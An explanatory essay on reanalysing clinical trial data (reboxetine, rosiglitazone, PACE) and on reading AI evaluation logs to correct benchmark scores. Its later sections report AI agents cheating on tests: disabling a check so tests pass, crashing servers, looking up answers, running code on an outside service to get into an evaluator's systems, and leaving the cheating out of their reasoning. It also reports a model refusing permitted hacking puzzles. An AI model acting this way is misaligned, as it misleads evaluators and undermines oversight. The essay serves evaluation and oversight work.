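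In the newest study, *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (Burgwinkel, Chiam and colleagues, 2026), five teams of doctoral students reanalysed a single German trial of adding the drug oxaliplatin to standard treatment for rectal cancer. Most of the teams reproduced the trial's main result, on how long patients survived without the disease returning.

| How the researchers found the trials | Reanalysed | Different conclusion |
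|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses published by March 2014 | 37 | 13 (35%) |
| Two journals that required data sharing | 17 of 37 | None, though one could not be repeated |
| Random sample of main trials behind EU approvals | 10 of 62 | None |
| Random sample from data-sharing platforms | 21 of 62 | At most 3, before a second check |
| One rectal cancer trial, five teams | 1 | None |

Across the second and third rows, the researchers could fully check 26 trials, and none of the trials' conclusions changed. Even if these were a random sample of all trials, that result would be compatible with conclusions changing in up to about 11% of trials.

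### Why the rates differ

Much of the gap comes from who chooses the trials. A reanalysis is published only if someone thinks the trial is worth revisiting and a journal thinks the result is worth printing, and both are more likely when the result is new. Siebert and colleagues found three reanalyses among articles from data-sharing platforms. The reanalysis of Study 329 contradicted the original, another suggested that the TORCH trial had overestimated its treatment's effect, and the third agreed with the original.

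Samples of trials have the opposite bias, because data holders decide whether to release the data. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that authors who are confident in their results may be more willing to share. If a third of the 20 trials without usable data had reached wrong conclusions, the rate for all 37 would be 18%, but the team would still have found no wrong conclusions in the 17 trials it could reanalyse.

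An author's promise to share data does little to make the data available. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. Authors declared in 334 of the articles that they would share data, but only two anonymised datasets were publicly available on a journal's website. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues, 2022) compared 65 trials published before the journals' data-sharing policy with 65 published after it, and found no association between the policy and data sharing.

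The rates also depend on whether the reanalysts repeat the original method, as Naudet's team did, or change it. In the earlier survey, 18 of the 37 reanalyses used a different statistical approach from the original, and 12 defined or measured the outcome differently. Repeating a method tests whether the original analysts did what they said they did. A new method is more likely to produce a different answer even when nobody has made a mistake, because it tests whether the conclusion depends on the original analysts' choices.

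Researchers disagree about what counts as a different result. Naudet's team had planned to count any difference of more than 2%, but dropped the rule after a few reanalyses because it was sometimes meaningless. Siebert and colleagues discussed any effect that moved by more than 0.10 on a standardised scale. In one esketamine trial, the effect on relapse went from −0.45 in the original analysis to −0.57 in the reanalysis, but they judged that the conclusion was the same. Conclusions can also change without much change in the numbers. Ebrahim's team counted 13 new conclusions but only ten changes in the direction, size or statistical significance of an effect, so at least three of the new conclusions came from reanalyses with none of these changes.

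Whether one counts studies or individual estimates can matter just as much. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (ACS-NSQIP) arthroplasty studies* reanalysed 11 studies of joint replacement that used an American surgical database. Conclusions changed in seven of the 11 studies (64%), but only 34 of the 268 individual estimates (13%) switched between harmful and protective. These were observational studies, so analysts had to decide how to adjust for differences between patients. Randomisation removes much of the need for such adjustment, which may be one reason that trials' conclusions change less often on reanalysis.

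### Three kinds of error

A low rate of changed conclusions is reassuring only about the errors that a reanalysis can detect. Analysts can miscalculate, authors can report a trial selectively, and whole trials can go unpublished. An outsider needs a different record to find each of these problems.

| Error | Records that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | Patient-level data, statistical code and the randomisation list |
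| Selective reporting within a trial | Dated protocol and amendments, registry entry, clinical study report |
| Missing trials | Registries, ethics committees' and regulators' files, the sponsor's own list of trials |

Burgwinkel and colleagues describe a 2018 article on a self-management programme for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. A coding error had swapped the two groups, which made a harmful programme look beneficial. The authors found the error during a later analysis of their own data and retracted the article after ten months. An outsider who reran the code on the same dataset would have got the same wrong answer, and would have had to compare the dataset with the randomisation list to find the error.

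Other mistakes come from choosing the wrong statistical method. *Mislabeling and inappropriate analysis* criticises a trial of heat education for farm workers, who worked in crews. Members of a crew share the same conditions, so the analysis should not treat them as independent. When the trial's authors reran one of their models to allow for this, two of its three significant effects were no longer significant. The critics had asked to do the reanalysis themselves. The authors did not provide the raw data, although they had said in their article that they would on reasonable request.

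With selective reporting, the calculations can be correct even though the authors chose the outcome after seeing the results. In Study 329, for example, the reanalysts agreed with the sponsor's efficacy figures. Burgwinkel and colleagues also describe a prominent article on the painkiller celecoxib, which reported less major bleeding than with similar drugs, based on six-month results. The protocol had specified one year, and regulators who analysed the one-year results could not confirm the benefit.

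Switching of primary outcomes still seems to be common. *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, by Cristea, Naudet and colleagues, examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Trial investigators had registered 69 of them in advance, and in 24 of those (35%) the primary outcomes in the article differed substantially from the registered ones. The other 61 had no valid advance registration, so readers could not use a registry to check for a switch. Siebert and colleagues found no switched primary outcomes in their ten trials, perhaps because regulators examine such trials closely before approving a drug.

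**Missing trials.** Even a complete record of one trial can't show that another trial exists. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, therefore started with 347 protocols that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. By July 2024, results were available for 276 of the trials (80%). Results were available for 92% of company-sponsored trials and 66% of the others, mainly because companies posted far more results in registries.

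Missing trials do not always change a meta-analysis's results. *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* added 29 missed trials to 20 meta-analyses, and on average the results stayed the same, but the added trials typically had only about a tenth of the weight in each meta-analysis. Rerunning a meta-analysis would not reveal missing trials. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, found that others could reliably repeat pooled results if they had the data or the code, but a repeatable result can still omit most of the patients.

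### Reboxetine

When the German agency IQWiG was reviewing newer antidepressants, it asked Pfizer for a complete list of its published and unpublished trials of reboxetine (Edronax), which Pfizer sold in Germany. Pfizer supplied a list of published trials and some documents from its European applications, but not the full list. IQWiG searched the literature and found at least 16 trials with about 4,600 patients. Only about 1,600 of those patients were in trials with sufficient published data, according to an article by IQWiG researchers that the blog PharmaGossip (2010) reprinted.

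IQWiG abandoned the analysis rather than pool the available data, because it reasoned that the result would be biased. In June 2009 it publicly accused Pfizer of concealing data, in the press release *Pfizer conceals study data* (2009). Its director, Peter Sawicki, called the company's conduct "deception through concealment". In Vivo Blog's *Pfizer deceives while GSK shines* (2009) reported that Pfizer told a German newspaper it had made "sufficient data available". According to CBS News' *Pfizer Violated Own Rules to Hide Depression Drug Studies*, GSK had given IQWiG a full database of studies on its own antidepressant, bupropion XL, so Pfizer could hardly argue that the request was impossible.

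Pfizer relented within months. In November IQWiG posted *Information on studies of reboxetine* (2009), Pfizer's list of 24 numbered trials, eight more than IQWiG's search had found. IQWiG could not legally force disclosure. Its main leverage was that it could refuse to evaluate the drug and say why, and its statement that month (2009) attributed the release to public pressure.

Eyding and colleagues at IQWiG then carried out the full analysis, *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (2010). They pooled 13 double-blind trials in adults that lasted at least six weeks and compared reboxetine with placebo, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant), or both. One person extracted the data and judged each trial's risk of bias, and another checked the work. The outcomes were whether patients recovered or improved, whether they had any adverse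 event, and whether they left the trial because of one.

The team also compared the published trials of reboxetine with the unpublished ones. Pharmafile's *Researchers unearth Pfizer's buried data* (2010) reported that 74% of the patient data were unpublished. The published trials had overestimated the drug's benefit by 115% against placebo and by 23% against other antidepressants, and had underestimated its harm. The team concluded that reboxetine was "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant".

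Pfizer replied that it disclosed its trial results to regulators worldwide and that reboxetine remained an effective treatment, according to PharmaTimes' *IQWiG analysis slams Pfizer's antidepressant reboxetine*. Roche had made a similar argument about Tamiflu. Disclosure to regulators did not help doctors, who could see only about a quarter of the evidence on reboxetine. Complete summary results for the unpublished trials were enough to overturn the favourable picture of the drug, without patient-level data.

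### Rosiglitazone

The dispute over GSK's diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) was harder to resolve with summary results. In May 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled the numbers of heart attacks and deaths in 42 trials with 27,847 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone than on placebo or other treatments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98% higher. The odds of death from cardiovascular causes were 64% higher, but not quite statistically significant. In July, an FDA advisory panel voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of the drug class.

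Most of the trials were short, and none was designed to study heart disease, so events were rare. *Bayesian Random-Effects Meta-Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that went to the FDA in 2010. In 15 of them, no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21, all the events occurred in one treatment group.

Such trials are hard to analyze because calculating an odds ratio involves dividing by the number of events in the comparison group. Suppose that one of 500 patients on the drug has a heart attack and none of 500 on placebo does. The odds ratio is then infinite, so statisticians often add a small number to every count. Adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of about 3, and adding 0.1 gives about 11. The correction can also produce an apparent effect when there were no events at all. If nobody has a heart attack among 1,000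 patients on the drug and 500 on placebo, adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.5, as if the drug had halved the risk.

Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, reanalysed the summary data with other reasonable methods to see how much the result depended on that choice. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that under some alternative corrections the increase in heart attacks was no longer statistically significant. That does not show that the drug was safe. The original interval had barely excluded "no effect", so even a small change of method could make the interval include it.

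Patient-level data can remove some of this uncertainty. In two-thirds of the 54 trials, a larger share of patients dropped out of the control group than the rosiglitazone group. If investigators in those trials stopped recording events when patients left, they observed the rosiglitazone group for longer and would have counted more heart attacks there even if the drug were harmless. With each patient's dates, an analyst can calculate the rate of heart attacks per year of observation. An analyst with the underlying medical records can also apply one definition of a heart attack to every trial. Neither step would create more events, so the estimate would still be imprecise.

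RECORD, a large trial designed for the question, was more informative. It assigned 4,447 people with diabetes to add either rosiglitazone or another standard drug to their treatment. According to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*, the trial found more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no overall increase in cardiovascular illness or death. Its results on heart attacks were inconclusive, according to the same paper. The drug was nevertheless withdrawn in Europe and heavily restricted in the United States.

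The FDA also asked the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge RECORD's events again. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* reports that the institute confirmed the original findings. This result supported the sponsor, though many people had expected the opposite.

### Reanalysts who want a result

Companies often object that reanalysts have interests too. Some have worked for plaintiffs, as two members of the Study 329 team had, and others publicly criticised the trial before reanalysing it. Even an analyst with no stake in the drug may search for a striking result.

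The investigators who ran PACE, a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, made this kind of complaint about a reanalysis by Wilshire and colleagues. The investigators had reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and graded exercise helped patients more than specialist medical care alone. Wilshire's team used an earlier version of the investigators' scoring method and reported "null outcomes".

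In their reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the investigators objected that Wilshire's team seemed to have no clear advance plan, had used only part of the data, and had left out one of the four treatment groups. They added that both therapies were significantly better than medical care alone before Wilshire's team corrected for multiple testing. The team had multiplied the P values by five or six, but the investigators thought two was appropriate. Doubling a P value of 0.02 gives 0.04, which is still significant, but multiplying it by five gives 0.10, which is not.

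The investigators were defending their own trial and had changed the scoring method themselves. They said the final, approved version was better and that the earlier one gave similar relative effects. Each side could therefore accuse the other of choosing the analysis that suited it.

A hypothetical trial shows how easy that is. A company assigns 100 people to an antidepressant and 100 to placebo. Twenty people on the drug and ten on placebo leave early. Of those who stay, 50 on the drug and 42 on placebo respond to treatment. Of those who leave, four on the drug and three on placebo had responded by then.

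| What the analyst does with people who left | Response on drug | Response on placebo | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them all as failures | 50 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 8 points | 0.26 |
| Uses their last score | 54 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 9 points | 0.20 |
| Leaves them out | 50 of 80 | 42 of 90 | 16 points | 0.04 |

A sponsor would prefer the last row, and a critic would prefer the first. Excluding participants from the analysis is the hardest choice to defend because it upsets the balance that randomisation created, but an analyst might argue that it measures the drug's effect in people who can tolerate it.

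The analyst also has to choose between two definitions of response and between results at week eight and week twelve. They must decide whether to adjust for differences between hospitals and whether to include people who never took a dose. With two options for each of these four decisions and three ways to handle the people who left, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible analyses.

If the drug had no effect and the 48 analyses were independent, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would significantly favour the drug, and the same chance that at least one would significantly favour placebo. The real chances are lower because all the analyses use the same patients, but they are well above the 2.5% for a single analysis.

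### How well the remedies work

A plan fixed before anyone sees the data is the most direct remedy, because it commits the analyst to one of the 48. Siebert and colleagues had their overall protocol peer-reviewed, registered a plan for each trial, and told the reanalyst not to look for the published results. The blinding was imperfect because the reanalyst knew that regulators had approved the drugs and could guess that most of the trials had succeeded.

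A trial's protocol can also leave much of the analysis open. For seven of the 23 primary analyses, reanalysts confirmed the conclusions only after an extra step, in which they could consult the sponsor's more detailed statistical plan and correct any differences. If they had stopped at the protocol, they might have reported that they could not confirm some of those conclusions. A fixed plan for reanalysis is therefore much more useful if it starts from the sponsor's statistical plan and explains any departure from it.

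Two or more independent teams can show how far a result depends on the analyst, as the two reviews of rhBMP-2 did. But they cannot detect a fault in data they all share. The five teams in the rectal cancer study could not fully reproduce the figures on how often the cancer returned near its original site, and later learned that the original analysis had included 19 records missing from the shared dataset. The teams were also not fully independent, because they attended the same lectures, some given by people who had worked on the trial.

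Open code reveals decisions that an article leaves out or describes wrongly. Naudet's team had the code for only seven trials, but they found the error in the suicide-prevention trial by reading it. In the rectal cancer article, the link to the protocol and code no longer worked, and the printed age groups were wrong by a year. The teams could match the results for those groups only after they shifted the boundary. Code is less useful for finding errors made before the analysis began, such as events that trial staff never copied from the case report forms. Naudet and colleagues acknowledge that they were less likely to reach a different conclusion because the original teams had already cleaned and coded the data.

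A published reply from the sponsor or investigators can also correct errors in a reanalysis. Siebert and colleagues counted one patient too many in a trial of the multiple sclerosis drug cladribine. The sponsor explained that the same person had been screened twice, which the anonymised data did not show. The PACE reply could not settle that dispute, but it gave readers specific objections to check. A reply is most useful when the reanalysts have also published their code and, where their contract allows, their data.

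All these safeguards take work. The rectal cancer project took its five teams several hundred hours in total, and few researchers volunteer for such checks. Between 2000 and 2016, only two of 172 data requests to a US government repository for heart, lung and blood research were made to reproduce a result.

AI could make reproduction much faster. Burgwinkel and colleagues cite a tool called Reproducibility Copilot, which cut the time to reproduce a study from more than 30 hours to about one, though in March 2026 they knew of no published clinical trial that AI had fully reproduced. Such a tool would also let an analyst run all 48 versions of an analysis in an afternoon and publish only one, so a dated plan will matter more as the work gets faster.

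## What AI evaluation logs contain, and what reading them has changed

When companies test the AI models they build, most readers see only the scores. The testing software also saves an evaluation log, a full record of the prompts, settings, model outputs, tool calls, errors and grading. The readable part of the log is the transcript, which shows step by step the instructions the model received, what it wrote and what it did in one run. People who read these logs have found scores that were much too low, scores that were slightly too high, and a gap between two agents' scores that came mostly from the grading.

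### How evaluators test an AI agent

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. In tau-Bench Airline, a test by the company Sierra, the agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline. The test has 50 tasks, and in each one a second AI model plays the customer.

A customer might ask to cancel a cheap ticket that the airline's policy does not allow passengers to cancel. The scaffold, the software around the model, gives the model the policy and tools for looking up and changing reservations. When the model calls a tool, the scaffold runs it and returns the result. The model should find the booking, check the policy and refuse, even if the customer keeps asking. When the conversation ends, the grader, a program with an answer key, compares the airline's database with the state it should be in. If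 they match, the agent passes the task. The score summarises the results across all tasks. Another program, the harness, runs all these parts and saves the log.

### The parts of a log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. Each part has a rough equivalent in clinical trial records.

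| Part of the log | What it holds | Nearest trial record | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instructions, system prompt, tools, limits on time or cost | Protocol | A protocol names the primary outcome in advance. The inputs do not show which tests or runs the developer left out. |
| Execution | The model's reasoning and messages, its tool calls, the results and any errors | Medical notes and completed case report form | Software writes this part automatically, so nobody has to notice an event and choose words for it. |
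| Outputs and grading | Final answer, grading rule, the grader's decision | The outcome recorded for one patient in the patient-level data | An agent can sometimes interfere with the grading. |

The closest match is between the execution and the medical notes, because each is the first record of what happened and the later figures depend on it. The execution can also have gaps. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leaves GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because the institute did not have full access to those models' reasoning.

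AI evaluation has no close equivalent of the clinical study report, which covers a whole trial and follows a common guideline. Developers' reports on new models come nearest, but they vary widely. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results, so readers could rarely compare a developer's figure with anyone else's.

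An evaluator who doubts a score can rerun the test, which is impossible with a trial's patients. But if the task or the grader is faulty, the second run will usually give the same wrong score.

### Faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues ran tau-Bench Airline on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They searched the logs for tasks with a success rate below 5% and for signs that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, which should not happen on a sound task. From these cases they developed a rubric for deciding whether a failure was due to the agent or the test. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to failed runs, with access to the policy and the answer key. The researchers then checked each task themselves.

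They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed the price but not the cabin.

The test's usual score is strict. It estimates the chance that an agent would succeed in all of several attempts at the same task, because an airline needs an agent that gets a request right every time. For five attempts the measure is called pass^5:

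pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ [C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)]

T is the number of tasks, nᵢ is the number of attempts at task *i*, and cᵢ is the number that succeeded. C(a, 5) is the number of ways to choose five things from *a*. If an agent tries a task ten times and succeeds eight times, there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, and 56 of those sets contain only successes. The agent scores 56/252, or 22%, on that task, although it succeeded in 80% of its attempts.

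Across the 13 models, the average pass^5 was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. The 25 faulty tasks had acted almost entirely as automatic failures. The average score on the full test was equivalent to full credit on 10.4 tasks (20.8% of 50), and the sound tasks accounted for 10 of those (40.0% of 25), leaving only 0.4 from the faulty ones.

Under the rubric, judges were to stop if a run had passed, so they looked only for faults that made scores too low. The test can also make scores too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites an earlier audit which found that tau-Bench counts empty responses as successes. Reviewing the passing runs might therefore bring the average back down somewhat.

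Kirgis and colleagues compared their hand-checked list with three others to see how much the result depended on the reviewer. One was by a team at Amazon that had already reviewed the same test, though Kirgis and colleagues discovered that review only after finishing their own.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the hand-checked list (precision) | Share of the 25 listed tasks found (recall) |
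|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. Two teams that each flagged about half the tasks at random would have agreed on about 25, so the faults are mostly real, but the exact figure of 25 depends on judgement. The AI judges found nearly everything on the list, but they also flagged many tasks that the researchers considered sound. The judges' recall may be overstated, because the researchers already had their first results when they did the hand check.

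On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but the logs showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Kirgis and colleagues work at Princeton, UK AISI and several other research groups, and were outsiders to Sierra and the model developers. Their study shows that researchers can correct a score by reading logs, but the team had run the tests themselves, so they did not need anyone to agree to share the logs.

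### Refusals that counted as failures

UK AISI also read logs from its own tests. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* examines 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which each attempted each of 71 hacking puzzles ten times. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. The models came from two developers, which UK AISI did not name.

The institute counted a puzzle as solved if a model solved it at least once in ten attempts, a much easier standard to meet than pass^5. By that count, the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles. Staff then read a sample of failed runs, counted the messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, and had another AI model search some of them for particular statements.

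One model, labelled B4, refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typically did so by entering an apology into the flag-submission tool, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded each refusal as a failure, just as if the model had tried and lacked the skill. Three other models often stopped partway through and asked the user for help or declared the puzzle unsolvable.

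B4's score was probably too low, but the logs aren't enough to work out by how much. If its refusals were spread evenly, B4 would still have had about seven real attempts at each puzzle, and the refusals would hardly have lowered its best-of-ten score. If they were concentrated on certain puzzles, B4 may never have tried those. On seven of the ten unsolved puzzles that the institute plotted, B4 barely used the main tools for running code, which suggests that the refusals were concentrated.

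Using an AI model to search 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30. At that rate, searching all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100 for each kind of statement, and probably less because successful runs are shorter. The institute only spot-checked the results and acknowledged that a statistical check would have been better.

As a government body, UK AISI is independent of the developers. But it wrote the puzzles, ran the tests and read the logs, so no outsider has checked its reading. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, UK AISI encourages other evaluators to review their transcripts the same way.

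### Models that cheat

Other logs show agents passing tasks they had not really solved. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its old logs for such cases. Hamin and Edelman's overview of the findings defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. The definition does not require the model to know it is breaking a rule.

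| Test | How models cheated | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (attacking known security flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

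In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data. The grader detected only that the server had stopped responding. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it turned the check off instead.

These figures are lower bounds because the AI reviewers may have missed some cases. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three AI reviewers scored each transcript, and the reported cases are those with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. CAISI says people then confirmed every successful case. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it at least once, and none succeeded.

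The scores were therefore too high, though only slightly on two of the three tests. The 4.8% matters more the less often models succeeded. If they had passed in 20% of the logs, about a quarter of their successes would have been false, compared with 6% if they had passed in 80%. CAISI, like UK AISI, was reading logs from its own tests of other organisations' models.

Kirgis and colleagues argue against counting these as real successes, because a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. An agent that copied a bug fix from the next version of the software cannot do the same with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. Some people would count them as real successes, because a model that finds the answer online has achieved its goal.

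By July 2026 UK AISI was looking for attempts to cheat as well as successful cheating. All five models in its analysis tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, the model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

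UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them. The study also found that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong in less than half of their answers. A record of a model's actions is therefore better evidence of what it did than its own account.

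### An outsider regrades published logs

Yangze Liu of Shandong University came closest to doing what the reanalysts of drug trials did. Liu had no part in the original tests and worked only from published logs. Most came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues introduced in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). The team had recorded 21,730 runs and, by reading the logs, had already found agents that looked up the answers online and one that booked flights with the wrong credit card.

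HAL had tested nine models on tau-Bench Airline with two scaffolds. Tool-Calling was designed for the test, and the Generalist was designed for many kinds of task. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling, so a reader might have concluded that a general-purpose agent performs worse at specialised work.

Liu found that the grader had checked 51% of the Generalist's runs, compared with 98% of the other runs. The grader starts when a conversation formally ends. The simulated customer often did not answer the Generalist's final message with the expected stop signal, so the grader never started and the harness stored the run as a failure. When Liu replayed the Generalist's recorded actions and applied the test's own grading rule, its success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

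Most of that gain came from tasks in which the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. The scaffold designed for the test had also received credit for such runs, so the comparison is now fair. But the higher score is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose only from 28% to 33%. In each of the 23 regraded runs that passed those tasks, the log shows the agent had made the required change.

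The logs also contained errors. The grader carries out the actions in the answer key to work out the correct final state, and in 68% of 2,334 records the harness had saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions, all of it from the answer key.

Regrading can also go wrong. When Liu regraded some older logs with the official software for a related test, tau²-bench, four scores fell by 59 to 82 points because the software had misread the file type. It printed the scores without reporting an error. Liu's first report on HAL also missed 73 runs that the grader had checked, and Liu later posted a correction.

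Liu reported the problems to HAL's maintainers on 3 September 2026. By 7 October the maintainers had reproduced them, along with a third error that doubled the reported cost of many runs, and had added warnings to the website. They acted far faster than the journal that published Study 329. But HAL's published scores have not changed, and people who had already downloaded the logs will not see the warnings unless they return to the site.

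### Who publishes logs, and what they publish

Several public leaderboards now release logs along with scores. SWE-bench posts the logs of submitted agents. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, users discovered that agents could find a bug's eventual fix in the software's version history, and could then use those logs to see how much this had affected the rankings. HAL encrypts its logs but publishes the password, presumably to keep the tasks out of the training data that developers collect from the web.

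Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, relies on its users to find cheating by the people who submit agents. Its *leaderboard integrity update* names one agent that had encrypted solutions hidden in its program and another whose makers had uploaded the test files with it. The organisers removed both entries. They also changed a third agent's score to zero on the runs where it had downloaded solutions from the internet.

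Terminal-Bench now requires logs for every passing run. An AI judge will check them, and submitters can challenge its findings. These checks should catch undeserved passes, but they will not reveal undeserved failures like those in the airline test or UK AISI's puzzles, because submitters don't have to provide logs of failed runs.

*AgentLogs* (2026) gathered a much larger set of logs from ordinary work. It covers 635,886 sessions in which programmers used AI agents on public software projects, and includes the prompts, reasoning and tool calls. These logs show how agents behave on tasks that test designers did not choose, but such tasks have no reference answers to check the agents' work against.

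*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) proposes that evaluators routinely release, for every kind of test, each question, the exact input the model received, the settings, the model's response and its score. This is the closest match to a trial's patient-level data, with one record for each response instead of each patient. The paper presents OpenEval, a repository built to show that such releases are practical. It holds more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Much of it consists of results that other groups had already released in different formats.

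One of their examples is an old test of simple deduction, bAbI Task 15. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and almost all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. This pattern, which an average score could not have revealed, shows that the scores depended partly on which animals a model tended to name, and not only on its ability to reason.

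Publishing the questions could make a test useless if developers then train their models on them. The proposal responds that evaluators can hold some questions back, delay publication or check who is asking. It also argues that a public record of the questions makes it easier to detect when a developer has trained on them. A public record helps only if developers are willing to filter the questions out or outsiders can catch those that don't, so holding some questions back is safer.

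Evaluators might also object to the extra work, which would mainly be converting and uploading responses they have already generated. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) criticizes the proposal for not crediting earlier calls for the same thing, and says the main difficulty now is making expensive and complex agent tests reusable. OpenEval's format allows for tool use, but its published examples are question-and-answer tests.

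### Would better tests be enough?

Most of these errors came from badly designed tests, so one response is to fix the tests and stop worrying about the logs. CAISI now runs coding tests without internet access, limits which websites agents can reach in hacking tests, and tells agents on CVE-Bench that crashing the server without using the named flaw counts as a failure.

But reading transcripts showed CAISI which loopholes to close. Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. A fix can also create a new fault. One of CAISI's old rules barred agents from looking up "any additional information" about a security flaw, which would have ruled out downloading the software's source code, a normal step for a human researcher. A better test needs less correction, but someone still has to read the logs to check that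 it is an improvement.

### How far to trust AI judges

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so these studies relied on AI models to do much of the reading. Critics object that this replaces one unreliable measurement with another. The airline study gives this objection some support. If its researchers had accepted GPT-5's verdicts without checking, they would have discarded 12 tasks they considered sound.

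*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists several known weaknesses of AI judges. They sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, overlook things in the middle of a long transcript, or report statements the transcript doesn't contain. They can also favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which is a concern when GPT-5 judges runs by GPT-5.2.

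Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent judge. They add that having a judge read each transcript only a few times costs less than running more tests. CAISI made its judges more accurate when it gave them the intended solution and examples, and combined the verdicts of several models.

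How accurate a judge has to be depends on what it is used for. Suppose agents cheat in 50 of 10,000 runs, and a judge catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 45 real cases and about 498 false ones, so counting flagged runs would overestimate how often agents cheat by more than ten times. But the judge works well for finding cheating, because a person can read about 543 transcripts instead of 10,000 and still find most of the cases.

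The other five cases are harder to deal with because nobody will look at them. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to have people label a sample of both the transcripts the judge flagged and those it didn't, preferably without knowing its verdict.

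## Who may see AI evaluation logs, and what the drug precedent suggests

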